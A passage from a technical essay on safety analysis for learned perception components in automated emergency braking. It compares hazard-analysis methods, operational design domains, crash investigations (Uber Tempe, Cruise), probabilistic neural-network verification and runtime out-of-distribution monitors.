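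Ranum's comparison also makes the allowlist look more complete than it is. Default deny blocks unfamiliar programs, but it doesn't protect against unfamiliar inputs to approved ones. An approved word processor can run harmful instructions hidden in a document, so a list of 30 programs permits far more than 30 possible behaviours. An allowlist entry for a pedestrian detector, such as "clear daylight on a rural road", has the same weakness because it covers an enormous number of images.

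A short blocklist can still be useful alongside an allowlist. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a programmer's summary of the essay, accepts blocklists for spot fixes but considers them fatally flawed as the main defence. SMIRK's hand-written rule against flying pedestrians is such a spot fix. It removes one known kind of false alarm, and nobody would rely on it to recognise them all.

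### Missing functions, unmeasured variables and conflicts

Forgetting a success path makes an assessment too pessimistic, as with any missing path set, but forgetting a whole function makes it too optimistic, because the system needs every function and only one path for each. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the car's three subgoals has two independent success paths that each work 90% of the time (though the tyres would not really have a backup). Each subgoal then succeeds 99% of the time, and the car stops for about 97% of pedestrians. An analyst who forgets one path calculates 88%, while one who forgets a subgoal calculates 98%, missing about a third of the failures.

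Three Mile Island shows how easily people can overlook a function. Hydrogen burned in the containment building, and according to Hanauer the operators failed to diagnose or act on it. Corcoran and colleagues include combustible gas control in their list, but the function-based part of Combustion Engineering's guidelines covers only reactivity, heat removal, and pressure and inventory. Operators could restore all of these while hydrogen was still collecting outside the reactor.

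A recent US rule, the *Safety functions* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, makes limiting the release of radioactive material the primary safety function. Each developer must identify the supporting functions its plant needs, such as heat removal and control of chemical interactions. This is more flexible than a fixed list of ten functions, but a developer can still leave out one the plant needs.

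Engineers checking whether they have protected a function usually end up asking what could defeat it. In *Updating the Method of Objective Trees for Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Misak, 2018), each tree starts with an objective and the safety functions it requires, then lists the challenges to each function, the mechanisms behind those challenges and the provisions that prevent them. The lower half of the tree therefore depends on a list of threats. Misak revised trees that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 2005, partly because of lessons from the 2011 Fukushima accident. The list of threats grows with experience, even if the list of functions stays fairly stable.

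The approach also fails if nobody measures the variable that matters. The control room at Three Mile Island had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer. A light showed that the relief valve had received a signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The NRC's action plan after the accident included new instruments that would add about 100 indicators to a control room, according to Hanauer.

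More instruments help only if their readings are correct. Kisner and colleagues recommend comparing a sensor with others of the same and different kinds, and checking that its signal has the usual noise and responds to a small change in the plant. They note that crews often act on false alarms and bad data without these checks. Agreement between a pedestrian detector and a second one trained on the same images would be weak evidence, since both may miss the same person. A radar or a human driver provides a better comparison. But SMIRK has no sensor for dusk or fog, so its recognition path can appear available when it is not.

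Safety functions can also conflict. Operators at Three Mile Island had learned not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would lose normal control of the pressure if it did. But they had to keep pumping water in to keep the core covered. They protected pressure control at the expense of the coolant supply. A list that gave both functions equal weight would not have shown them which to sacrifice, so Corcoran and colleagues arrange safety functions in a hierarchy.

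An emergency brake has to stop for people without braking hard for anything else. SMIRK's safety cage helps prevent such unneeded braking, known as ghost braking, but it also cancels braking for some real pedestrians. Its developers could accept this because a driver can compensate when the system misses a pedestrian but not when it ghost brakes. In a car without a driver, no one could compensate for a missed pedestrian, so the developers would have to decide again which function matters more.

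## Methods that search for failures and the hazards they find

Most safety analysis methods start from possible failures, whereas nuclear engineers' lists of safety functions start from what has to go right. In NASA's fault tree handbook, Stamatelatos and colleagues give several arguments for starting from failures, using aircraft and missiles as examples. Some of these arguments apply better than others to a learned detector.

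### Why analyse failure

People agree more easily about failure than about success. Buyers who want an aircraft that flies high, fast and far with a big load may disagree about whether a design that gives up some of this is a success, but they will agree that a crash is a failure. Similarly, everyone agrees that a car should not hit a pedestrian. Agreement is harder for the pedestrian detector alone, because whether detecting someone three frames late counts as a failure depends on the car's speed and its distance from the person.

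Success also tends to be a matter of degree, while an event such as a valve not opening either happens or doesn't. A detector's many partial failures weaken this argument. There is also a difficulty in the handbook's own example of a drive to the office, where broken windscreen wipers are a minor annoyance in clear weather but a more serious failure in rain, so an analyst cannot rank the failure without knowing the conditions. The analyst can at least describe the broken wipers separately from the weather, but when a detector misses people in certain scenes, no one can describe the fault without describing the scenes.

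An analyst needs short descriptions of failures that are good enough to act on, such as "stuck open" for a valve. A detector's rare misses may have nothing in common that anyone can put into words, while its successes can be described briefly, if not quite accurately, as "finds upright pedestrians in daylight". So the argument that systems have fewer ways to fail than to succeed may not help an analyst of SMIRK, even though its detector on its own missed very few nearby pedestrians.

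Small failure probabilities are also easier to combine, because analysts can approximate the combined probability by adding them. This mattered more before software could calculate exact results, using techniques such as binary decision diagrams, which the handbook covers. A detector's failure probabilities also aren't always small, as SMIRK's results for partly hidden pedestrians showed. Multiplying them is risky too, because misses in consecutive images are often related. A detector that misses a pedestrian in 7% of images would miss one in two consecutive images only 0.5% of the time if the misses were independent, but whatever hid the pedestrian in the first image is usually still there in the second.

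The remaining argument is that a few fault trees can cover a complex system. Analysts of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, drew only three, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, these gave a complete overview of the system, while analyzing success can require several hundred models. This argument holds up best for learned systems. SMIRK's developers needed only two hazards to cover nearly everything that could go wrong.

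An analyst of a learned system therefore has good reason to start from a few unwanted outcomes, but less reason to expect a manageable list of causes. The fault tree for a missed pedestrian, for example, soon reaches "the detector reports nothing", which the analyst cannot break down further.

### Starting from the parts: FMEA

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts at the other end, with the components. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied it to a system much like SMIRK, which warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. An analyst proceeds as follows:

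1. Divide the system into components.
2. Write down what each component is for.
3. List how each one could fail, the possible causes and the effect on the system.
4. Score the severity of the effect, its likelihood and the difficulty of detecting the cause from 1 to 5, and multiply the three scores.
5. Choose countermeasures.

In one of their entries, the car fails to switch from automatic to manual braking because of a software defect. It scores 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of a possible 125, the joint highest score. The entry for object detection, "erroneous radar and camera", scores 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, and only one of the 21 entries scores lower. That ranking would be hard to defend for a learned detector, where missed objects are the main worry and testers may not know which misses to look for.

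FMEA has a sensible way to handle failure modes that nobody has analysed. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe two amplifiers that back each other up, each of which fails with probability one in 1,000. In 90% of failures the circuit stays open, which is harmless because the other amplifier carries on. Another 5% are short circuits, which disable the whole system. The last 5% consist of 28 other modes, and the analyst assumes that they all disable the system. The calculated probability of system failure from a single cause is then one in 5,000, which is probably too high, so the gap in the analysis does not make the system look safer than it is. This works because engineers know from experience with such amplifiers what share of failures falls into the unanalysed modes, but they have no such record for a new detector.

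Because the analyst examines one failure at a time, FMEA is poor at finding combinations of failures. It is also poorly suited to accidents in which every part works. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a 2016 crash in Florida that killed a Tesla driver when neither he nor the car's Autopilot braked for a lorry crossing the highway. US investigators concluded that the system could not identify a crossing lorry and that its designers had never meant it to, so an analyst looking for a failed component would have found none.

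### Starting from the design: HAZOP

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of five or six people asks how a system could deviate from its design and what each deviation would cause. The team usually applies guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than", to every signal or flow.

Suppose the team applies the guide word "more" to SMIRK's time to collision and asks how the calculated time could be longer than the real one. The software assumes that the pedestrian will keep moving as before. If someone standing in the road starts to run towards the car, the two will meet sooner than the software calculated, and the camera image may reach the detector too late even though no component has failed. SMIRK's operating conditions exclude pedestrians who change speed, but the car can still encounter them on real roads.

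Guide words are less useful for the detector itself. "No" and "late" lead the team to consider a missing or delayed report, but no guide word then leads it to consider that the detector might miss a person lying on the road. A team can look for deviations only from a specified design, and much of the specification for a learned component is missing. In HAZOP, the team also assumes that the system is safe if it behaves as designed, so it may not question whether the design was a good idea.

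### Starting from the accident: fault trees

A fault tree for SMIRK might start with the car hitting a pedestrian it had room to avoid. Either the brakes did not work, or both the system and the driver failed to apply them in time. The system fails if the radar or the detector misses the pedestrian, or if the safety cage rejects the image.

Apart from brake failures, every minimal cut set in this tree therefore pairs another failure with a driver who does not react. An FMEA table would show this less clearly because it lists failures one at a time. SMIRK's safety depends more on the driver's attention than on any one of its components. In a driverless version, the other failure in each pair would be enough to cause the accident.

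A fault tree covers only its own top event, so an analyst who draws this one will not find ghost braking. The method is good for working out how known failures combine, but someone has to supply both the accident at the top and the failures at the bottom.

### Starting from control: STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who specialises in system safety, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) from 2004 onwards because many accidents involve no broken part. As Dobbe recounts, she holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control:

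1. State the accidents to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands and the feedback.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be hazardous to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each hazardous command could come about. Often the controller, human or automatic, has a wrong picture of what it is controlling.

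In the braking system that Sulaman and colleagues analysed, a driver who brakes also resets the automatic system. An analyst can treat the reset as a command and ask what happens if it comes too early. A driver who taps the pedal and then hesitates might cancel the automatic braking that would have stopped the car, even though everything worked as designed.

Sulaman and colleagues included the reset in their STPA, but their table marks an early reset as not applicable. They classified no hazard from either of their analyses as human error, and they attribute this to the small role that people play in the system. But the driver can cancel the braking, which is a reason to doubt that explanation. STPA prompts analysts to ask useful questions, but analysts can still dismiss one too quickly.

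STPA can identify the hazard that a detector's software classifies the road as empty when someone is there, but even a careful analyst can't use it to learn what clothing, posture or light would cause the mistake. It also has no step for ranking hazards by severity or likelihood, so a team with a long list needs another way to decide what to fix first.

### How many hazards each method finds

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then counted the software safety requirements each group had written.

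| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA took about a quarter longer than FMEA and produced about a third more requirements, but the experiment had only nine group analyses, one for each pairing of method and system. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, so either no two methods ever led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or duplicates were counted more than once. In both cases the figures show each method's share of what the students reported. They don't measure how many hazards no group found.

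Sulaman and colleagues compared the methods on a system closer to the pedestrian detector and found almost no difference. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22. Of the 30 distinct hazards, STPA alone found 11, FMEA alone found eight, and both found 11. (Their diagram shows 13 shared hazards and nine from STPA alone, apparently because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries.) FMEA was as good as STPA at finding software errors. None of the hazards that only FMEA found involved an interaction between components, and STPA gave more detailed causes, especially delayed or missing signals.

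A different person carried out each analysis, so any difference in the results could come from the analysts rather than the methods. The STPA analyst had five years of research experience, while the FMEA analyst had 20 years in industry. Still, Sulaman and colleagues provide a useful check on earlier studies, many of which favoured STPA and, as they point out, involved its developers.

The most important result for a safety case is that almost two thirds of the hazards were on only one of the two lists, so a third analyst would probably have found more. Both analysts listed defective devices or software as possible causes of object detection failure, and the STPA also included communication errors. Neither analyst listed the possibility that a working detector could miss an unusual pedestrian.

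Using several methods seems sensible on this evidence. In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun and Li (2021) apply all four methods to an automatic emergency brake and also consider combining them. However, *From Hazard Identification to Control Design* (2025), a position paper on products with learned components, reports that practitioners rarely adopt FMEA or STPA, even though both could help them find risks early.

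### Listing the ways a learned component can cause harm

Some researchers have tried to give analysts a ready-made list for the learned component. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, define a hazard contribution mode as a way in which a learned component's output can lead the wider system into a hazardous state. They ask whether the output is accurate, meaning close enough to the correct or best answer, and whether its behaviour is what the developers expected from testing. This gives four modes:

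- **Expected and accurate.** A lane-keeping system correctly measures the distance to an old lane marking that road workers have removed but that is still visible, and steers the car out of its lane.
- **Expected with error.** Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem further away than it is, and the car drifts across it.
- **Unexpected and accurate.** A drone has learned that banking left avoids collisions, which is the best action by its training objective. But it does so in a head-on encounter, where the rules of the air require both aircraft to turn right.
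- **Unexpected with error.** A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake.

Hazards differ from failure modes because they include harmful outputs from a component that has not failed. A detector that correctly reports someone on a footpath behind a barrier could still make the car brake hard unnecessarily. Some failure modes are harmless and do not belong on the list of hazards. Smith and colleagues also separate the component's requirement from the safety limit. If the requirement is too loose, an output can satisfy it and still be dangerous.

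They describe their account of the modes as incomplete and offer it as a guide to use alongside FMEA. The four categories cover every output, since each output is either accurate or not and either expected or not, but only because they are very general. An engineer who knows that a detector can be unexpectedly wrong still does not know that it misses people who are lying down. The "unexpected" half of the list is especially hard to fill in, because anything the developers can name in advance is no longer entirely unexpected.

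Smith and colleagues conclude from this that better training data, objectives and tests can largely prevent the expected failure modes. For the unexpected ones, they rely more on monitors that detect trouble during operation and on a design that can recover from it. A condition-based argument also needs this kind of protection.

### Searching for failures automatically

A computer can try far more situations than a team of analysts. In falsification, engineers write the requirement as a number that is positive when the system satisfies it and negative when it does not. For an emergency brake, this could be the gap between car and pedestrian at their closest, minus a safety margin of one metre. An optimiser then varies the pedestrian's position, speed and direction in a simulator and looks for the lowest value:

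- Find a scenario *x* that makes the margin *r*(*x*) as small as possible. If *r*(*x*) < 0, the search has found a failure.

The worst scenario may be so strange that nobody cares about it, such as a pedestrian who sprints, stops and sprints back. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed for a system that prevents collisions between aircraft, looks instead for the most likely way to fail. The search chooses a disturbance *a* at each moment, such as a change in the pedestrian's walking speed or an error in a sensor reading, and tries to

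- maximise log *p*(*a*₁) + log *p*(*a*₂) + … + log *p*(*a*ₙ), subject to the run ending in a failure.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search favors a series of ordinary disturbances over one bizarre event. Its results depend on the probabilities the engineers assign. If they make sudden running very unlikely, the search will tend to leave it out.

Red teaming has the same aim but often relies on people who try to make a system fail. A red team could design a jacket that hides its wearer from the detector, then test it on a real road. People can think of attacks that no simulator includes, but they may stop when they run out of time or ideas.

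A single failure found by any of these searches is enough to refute the claim that the car always brakes, as long as the simulation is realistic. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, partly because failures may be rare. If the car fails in one of every 10,000 simulated scenarios, a thousand random runs have about a 90% chance of missing every failure (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

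An optimiser can do better, but only if near misses guide it towards failures. Braking distance often works this way, because a slightly faster car stops slightly closer to the pedestrian. A detector's errors can be more abrupt. The car may stop eight metres short in every run until one small change makes the detector miss the pedestrian, so the earlier runs don't help the optimiser find the failure. Engineers can replace the distance with the detector's confidence score, since the score may fall gradually before a miss. This helps less if the detector is confident that the road is empty.

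A search cannot find a failure that depends on something the simulator does not vary, however long it runs. SMIRK's simulated scenarios do not vary posture, for example, so an optimiser searching them would never produce a person lying on the road. Engineers also cannot calculate a failure rate from a guided search, because the optimiser chose the scenarios for their difficulty and they are not a random sample of driving.

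### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that worked on the investigation Cruise commissioned, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

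Of the methods here, STPA would probably have led to this hazard most directly, though such claims are easy to make in hindsight. Pulling over is a command, so an analyst using STPA has to ask when giving it would be hazardous. One answer is "when someone is under the car", and the analyst can reach it without knowing how the software might misclassify a collision. The analyst would then ask how the software could wrongly register the way as clear.

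This would have happened only if the analysts had included the period after a collision in their analysis. Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA to a collision-avoidance system, and none of their 22 hazards concerns what the car does after hitting someone. Their FMEA doesn't cover that period either.

A HAZOP team could have started from the collision report and asked what would happen if the software reported something "other than" the true type of impact. A team using FMEA could have listed the same error as a failure mode of the collision detector. Either way, the analysts would have found that the car might pull over when it should stay put. But they could easily have recorded this as an unnecessary manoeuvre and given it a low severity. To see the danger, they would also have had to imagine a person trapped at that moment.

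A fault tree would have included the manoeuvre only if someone had chosen a suitable top event, such as "the car moves while a person is in contact with it". If the top event was "the car hits a pedestrian", the tree would have covered only the events leading up to the impact. Automated search has the same weakness when the simulator ends each run at the first collision, which is a natural choice if failure is defined as a collision. To find the manoeuvre, the engineers would have to let the simulation continue after the collision and penalise any movement that injures the person further.

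Pulling over after a collision was also easy to overlook as a hazard because it was a safety measure. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash, and pulling over can prevent that. To find the hazard, an analyst had to ask when pulling over would do harm. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay stopped after a collision like this one.

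## Stating the conditions in which a learned component is safe

Engineers try to state where a car is safe in an operational design domain (ODD), the list of conditions on which a condition-based argument rests. Searching for failures cannot establish where the car is safe, though it can show that the car is unsafe in some situation. A reactor's operating limits are mostly bounds on quantities that instruments can measure, such as pressure. Many of the conditions that matter for a pedestrian detector are harder to describe, and some cannot be checked from a moving car.

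### Writing a domain

*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) quotes the definition of an operational design domain (ODD) from SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation. An ODD is the set of conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to function. It can cover the environment, geography, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. In practice, engineers specify an ODD by choosing attributes, giving each one a range, and naming what they exclude.

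Uber specified the conditions in which the cars it tested in Tempe, Arizona, could drive themselves. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists these conditions in its report on a fatal crash there in 2018. The cars could do so at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads that Uber had mapped, but not on highways. Uber excluded heavy rain, falling snow and snow on the ground. It set no limit on lighting, so the cars could drive themselves at night.

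A short domain for an emergency brake like SMIRK might look like this. The sun and visibility figures are invented, and most of the rest follows SMIRK's published conditions.

| Attribute | Inside the domain | Outside it | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Single-lane asphalt in open country | Towns, junctions, motorways | Map and satellite positioning |
| Car's speed | Up to 70 km/h | Anything faster | Speedometer |
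| Light | Sun at least 10° above the horizon | Dusk and night | Clock and light sensor |
| Weather | Dry, with 500 metres' visibility | Rain, fog, snow | Rain sensor and camera |
| Traffic | None | Any other vehicle | Radar |
| Pedestrians | At most one, upright | Groups, people sitting or lying down | The detector |
| Pedestrian's movement | Still, or straight at a constant speed below 15 km/h | Turning, speeding up, slowing down | The detector |

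The conditions in the last two rows differ from the others because nobody can enforce them. A driver can keep the car off a motorway but cannot stop someone from lying down in the road. The car cannot reliably check these conditions either, because it has to detect the person first, and the software cannot distinguish an undetected pedestrian from an empty road. These conditions are assumptions about the world, so the safety case needs evidence that they usually hold or that the car stays safe when they do not.

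The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes, since *k* attributes with *v* values each give *v*ᵏ combinations. Suppose the engineers divide the domain into seven bands of car speed, four directions of sunlight, three road shapes, five distances to the pedestrian, five sideways positions, four walking or running speeds and eight directions of movement. That gives 7 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 8 = 67,200 combinations. At ten seconds each, one computer could simulate them in about eight days. Adding ten kinds of clothing and three body sizes raises the total to just over two million, which would take nearly eight months.

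Testers often cover every pair of values instead of every combination, which would take only about a hundred scenarios here. That would probably reveal a detector that fails whenever dark clothes and low sun occur together, but it could miss one that fails only when the road also bends. Neither approach tests attributes that nobody listed.

### The written domain and the model's own

Ryan and McDermid think that the trouble goes deeper than missing attributes. Their objection runs roughly as follows:

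1. Safety engineers describe a domain in human terms, such as road layouts, weather and other road users, and use this description to choose the training data and the tests.
2. For ordinary equipment this works. Engineers can build a pump for a temperature range, a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it, and a human operator understands the limits much as the designers do.
3. A learned component responds to arrays of numbers and has no understanding of the context in which it operates.
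4. A situation can therefore lie inside the written domain and outside what the model handles. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, need not be the ones that are hard for the model.
5. Engineers who rely too heavily on the written domain will miss hazards and become falsely confident.

In one example, a widely used object detector labels a piece of street art on a building as a bus. No sensible list of road and weather conditions would exclude painted walls, and a person would not expect a painted wall to cause trouble.

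They think more data and a tighter description will at best "plug a few more holes". They would rather investigate the trained model to find out what it handles, then design protection for the gaps, retraining only when a gap is dangerous and there is no better way to deal with it.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which a single failure inside the written domain is enough to support. The fifth premise can be true to a greater or lesser degree. A false label on a wall does little harm if the car just treats a building as a large stationary object, so a safety case can still hold despite some mismatch if its writers know roughly how much there is.

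### The crash in Tempe

Ryan and McDermid also cite the crash that the NTSB investigated. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was on a mapped route, the road was dry, and the speed was within the 45 mph limit, so the scene met all of Uber's written conditions. The NTSB reconstructed how the software labelled her:

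| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
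| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in time for the car to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres within the software's own braking limits. But the software discarded her earlier positions whenever her label changed, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

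When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to intervene, but she was watching a television programme on her phone and took the wheel only 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB gives her inattention as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

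The crash is good evidence that a car can fail inside its written domain, though it is weaker evidence that people cannot describe the domain the software actually handles. The constantly changing label fits Ryan and McDermid's account of a model that responds to the world differently from us. But engineers decided to discard the history, make no allowance for jaywalkers and add the one-second delay, and a reviewer could have found all three decisions by reading the design. Uber could have stated one of its conditions in plain words, "Pedestrians cross only at crosswalks", and seen that it was false.

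Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own claim about a case it already knew, but it suggests that ordinary engineering could fix this flaw once somebody had found it.

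### Why people still have to write the domain

Even if Ryan and McDermid are right about the model, someone has to decide where the car may drive, and can only do so in human terms. A driver cannot follow an instruction to switch off the brake when certain numbers inside a network leave their usual range. Ryan and McDermid partly accept this. Their method starts from a human description, and they say that translating what they learn from the model back into terms useful to a safety analyst is a substantial challenge. They are unsure how feasible the whole approach is.

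A written domain can also serve as a claim to test, even if it doesn't describe how the model perceives anything. A failure inside the domain then counts against the claim. On this view, Uber's mistake was to list permitted conditions without enough evidence that the car was safe across all of them.

Researchers can partly connect the two descriptions. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a test problem in which one network draws a camera image of a vehicle ahead and a second estimates the distance from the image. The first network takes only five numbers as input: the intended distance and four that vary the surroundings. Verification tools treat the two networks as one and check that the estimate stays close to the intended distance throughout a range of those numbers. Another problem does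 the same for an aircraft on a taxiway, using its sideways position and heading.

An engineer can use a result about such a pair of networks because part of the range is in metres or degrees. But the result covers only the images that the first network can generate. If that network has never generated a person lying down, the result does not apply to one, and the engineer still has to think of posture.

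### Computing the safe inputs

A more direct way to investigate a model is to calculate which inputs it handles safely. Ordinary verification either proves that no input in a region violates the safety requirement or finds one that does. Two networks can therefore both fail even if one violates the requirement in only a tiny part of the region and the other violates it almost everywhere.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore ask for the complete set of safe inputs. This problem is #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Nobody expects to find an exact method that stays fast as the networks grow. Their approximate method, ε-ProVe, works with boxes, each of which gives a range for every input:

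1. Start with one box that covers the whole domain.
2. Pick *n* random points in the box and run the network on each.
3. If every output is safe, add the box to the safe list. If every output is unsafe, add it to the unsafe list.
4. If the outputs are mixed, cut the box in two along one input and repeat the process for each half.
5. Stop cutting when the boxes reach a minimum width ε, and leave any that are still mixed off the safe list.

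The last step can only omit safe inputs, which makes the list of safe conditions too pessimistic. The dangerous error occurs in step 3, when all the random points miss an unsafe patch and the box is wrongly listed as safe.

The sample size controls how large such a patch is likely to be. Let *R* be the share of each box that has to be safe. If the true share is lower, the chance that all *n* points come out safe is less than *R*ⁿ. To have confidence α in one box, choose *n* so that *R*ⁿ is at most 1 − α. With *m* boxes, all of them have to be right at once, so each needs a confidence of α^(1/*m*):

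- *n* ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/*m*))

For *R* = 0.995, α = 0.999 and a single box, ln 0.001 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 1,378.1, so 1,379 points are enough. For 10,000 boxes, 3,216 points per box are enough. The number rises slowly because each additional point makes a false entry less likely by a constant factor. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500 points per box.

| Network | Inputs | Safe share in the listed boxes | Safe share by another method | Time for ε-ProVe |
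|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 78.5% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 97.5% | 99.3% (estimate) | 27 seconds |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.7% | 67.6% (estimate) | 61 seconds |

The exact calculation for the small network took almost four hours. The estimates used a million random points and took under a second, but they give only the total share of safe inputs, not where those inputs are.

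Marzari and colleagues also offer a guarantee about how much of the safe area the method finds, but it is of little use at these settings. It holds only if 1 − *R* < εᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. For five inputs and *R* = 0.995, the minimum width ε must be more than a third of each input's range. The guarantee also assumes safe areas at least three times as wide as ε, which is wider than the whole domain. The evidence that the method finds most of the safe area therefore comes from the experiments.

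### What a "safe" box can still contain

An exact tool checked all 252 boxes that the method had listed as safe for another two-input network. Two of them contained unsafe points, in 0.031% and 0.049% of their volume, far below the permitted 0.5%. These results are about what one would expect, since 3,500 random points have roughly a one in three chance of missing a patch that fills 0.031% of a box. The guarantee limits the share of unsafe inputs but not how badly the network behaves on them. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee "weaker" than those of other probabilistic methods and adds limits on how far the true worst output may lie beyond the worst one in the sample.

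A small share of the volume can also be a large share of real driving. Suppose one input is the pedestrian's sideways distance from the car's path, from zero to ten metres, and the detector fails in a strip five centimetres wide. The strip is 0.5% of the range, so the box can pass. If the strip is at the kerb, where people stop before they cross, far more than one in 200 of the pedestrians the car meets will be in it.

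To find the risk, engineers have to weight each input by how often it occurs. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes how to combine this weighting with a search for failures. The search deliberately samples difficult cases, and engineers then weight each failure by its probability in normal operation divided by its probability in the search. In a runway detector study reported in the paper, 57% of the search's samples were failures, compared with 0.6% of random samples. After weighting, the estimated probability of failure was 0.58%.

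*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on the probability of a safe output. But the calculation needs a distribution of inputs, and nobody has a reliable one for everything pedestrians do. If the engineers assume that people never lie in the road, the limits won't account for the cases in which someone does.

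### How large a network these methods can handle

Progress has been fast on small problems. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) compared ε-ProVe with two alternatives on Dubinsrejoin, a hard control task. The aim was to cover 90% of the inputs that produce a chosen output. PREMAP, whose boxes contain only inputs that produce that output, reached 79% after 11 minutes. ε-ProVe reached 85% with nearly 5,000 boxes before it ran into memory problems. The paper's new method, RF-ProVe, builds many shallow decision trees and retests each candidate box with fresh samples. It reached 90% in about a minute with 136 boxes, and 0.3% of their contents did not produce the chosen output.

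They left out images, partly because the older methods already worked poorly and partly because a range of pixel values has little meaning for safety analysis. The number of boxes is also an obstacle. Cutting each input's range in half gives about four million boxes for 22 inputs. For the six million values in a high-definition colour frame, the number of boxes has 1.8 million digits.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) extends PREMAP to image networks and covers attacks that alter a small patch of the picture. It leaves larger image networks and transformers (the design behind many recent vision models) to future work.

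Yes-or-no verification tools can handle much bigger networks, but usually over much smaller regions. The 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tools had to determine whether slight changes to the pixels of a given photograph could alter its label. For transformers, the organisers used networks with only two or three layers and about 60% accuracy, and allowed each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range. A detector that passes such a test is safe from faint noise in one photograph. An operating condition such as "clear daylight on a rural road" covers more photographs than anyone could take, and most of them differ from each other by far more than 1/255.

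### Detecting that the car has left its domain

Nobody can compute the safe region for a camera image, so a safety case for a pedestrian detector has to rely on a runtime monitor, which checks during the drive whether the safety case's conditions still hold. Some monitors check whether the car is still within its written operating domain. Uber's software, for example, compared the road with its map and would switch on only on a mapped route, but the company relied on the operator to notice bad weather.

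Other monitors look for inputs unlike the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Dietterich describes two main kinds. One measures the distance from a new input to the nearest training example. The other fits a probability distribution to the training data and raises an alarm when a new input is very improbable. Distances between raw pixels are not useful, because a pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes thousands of pixels. Monitors therefore usually compare the features a network has learned.

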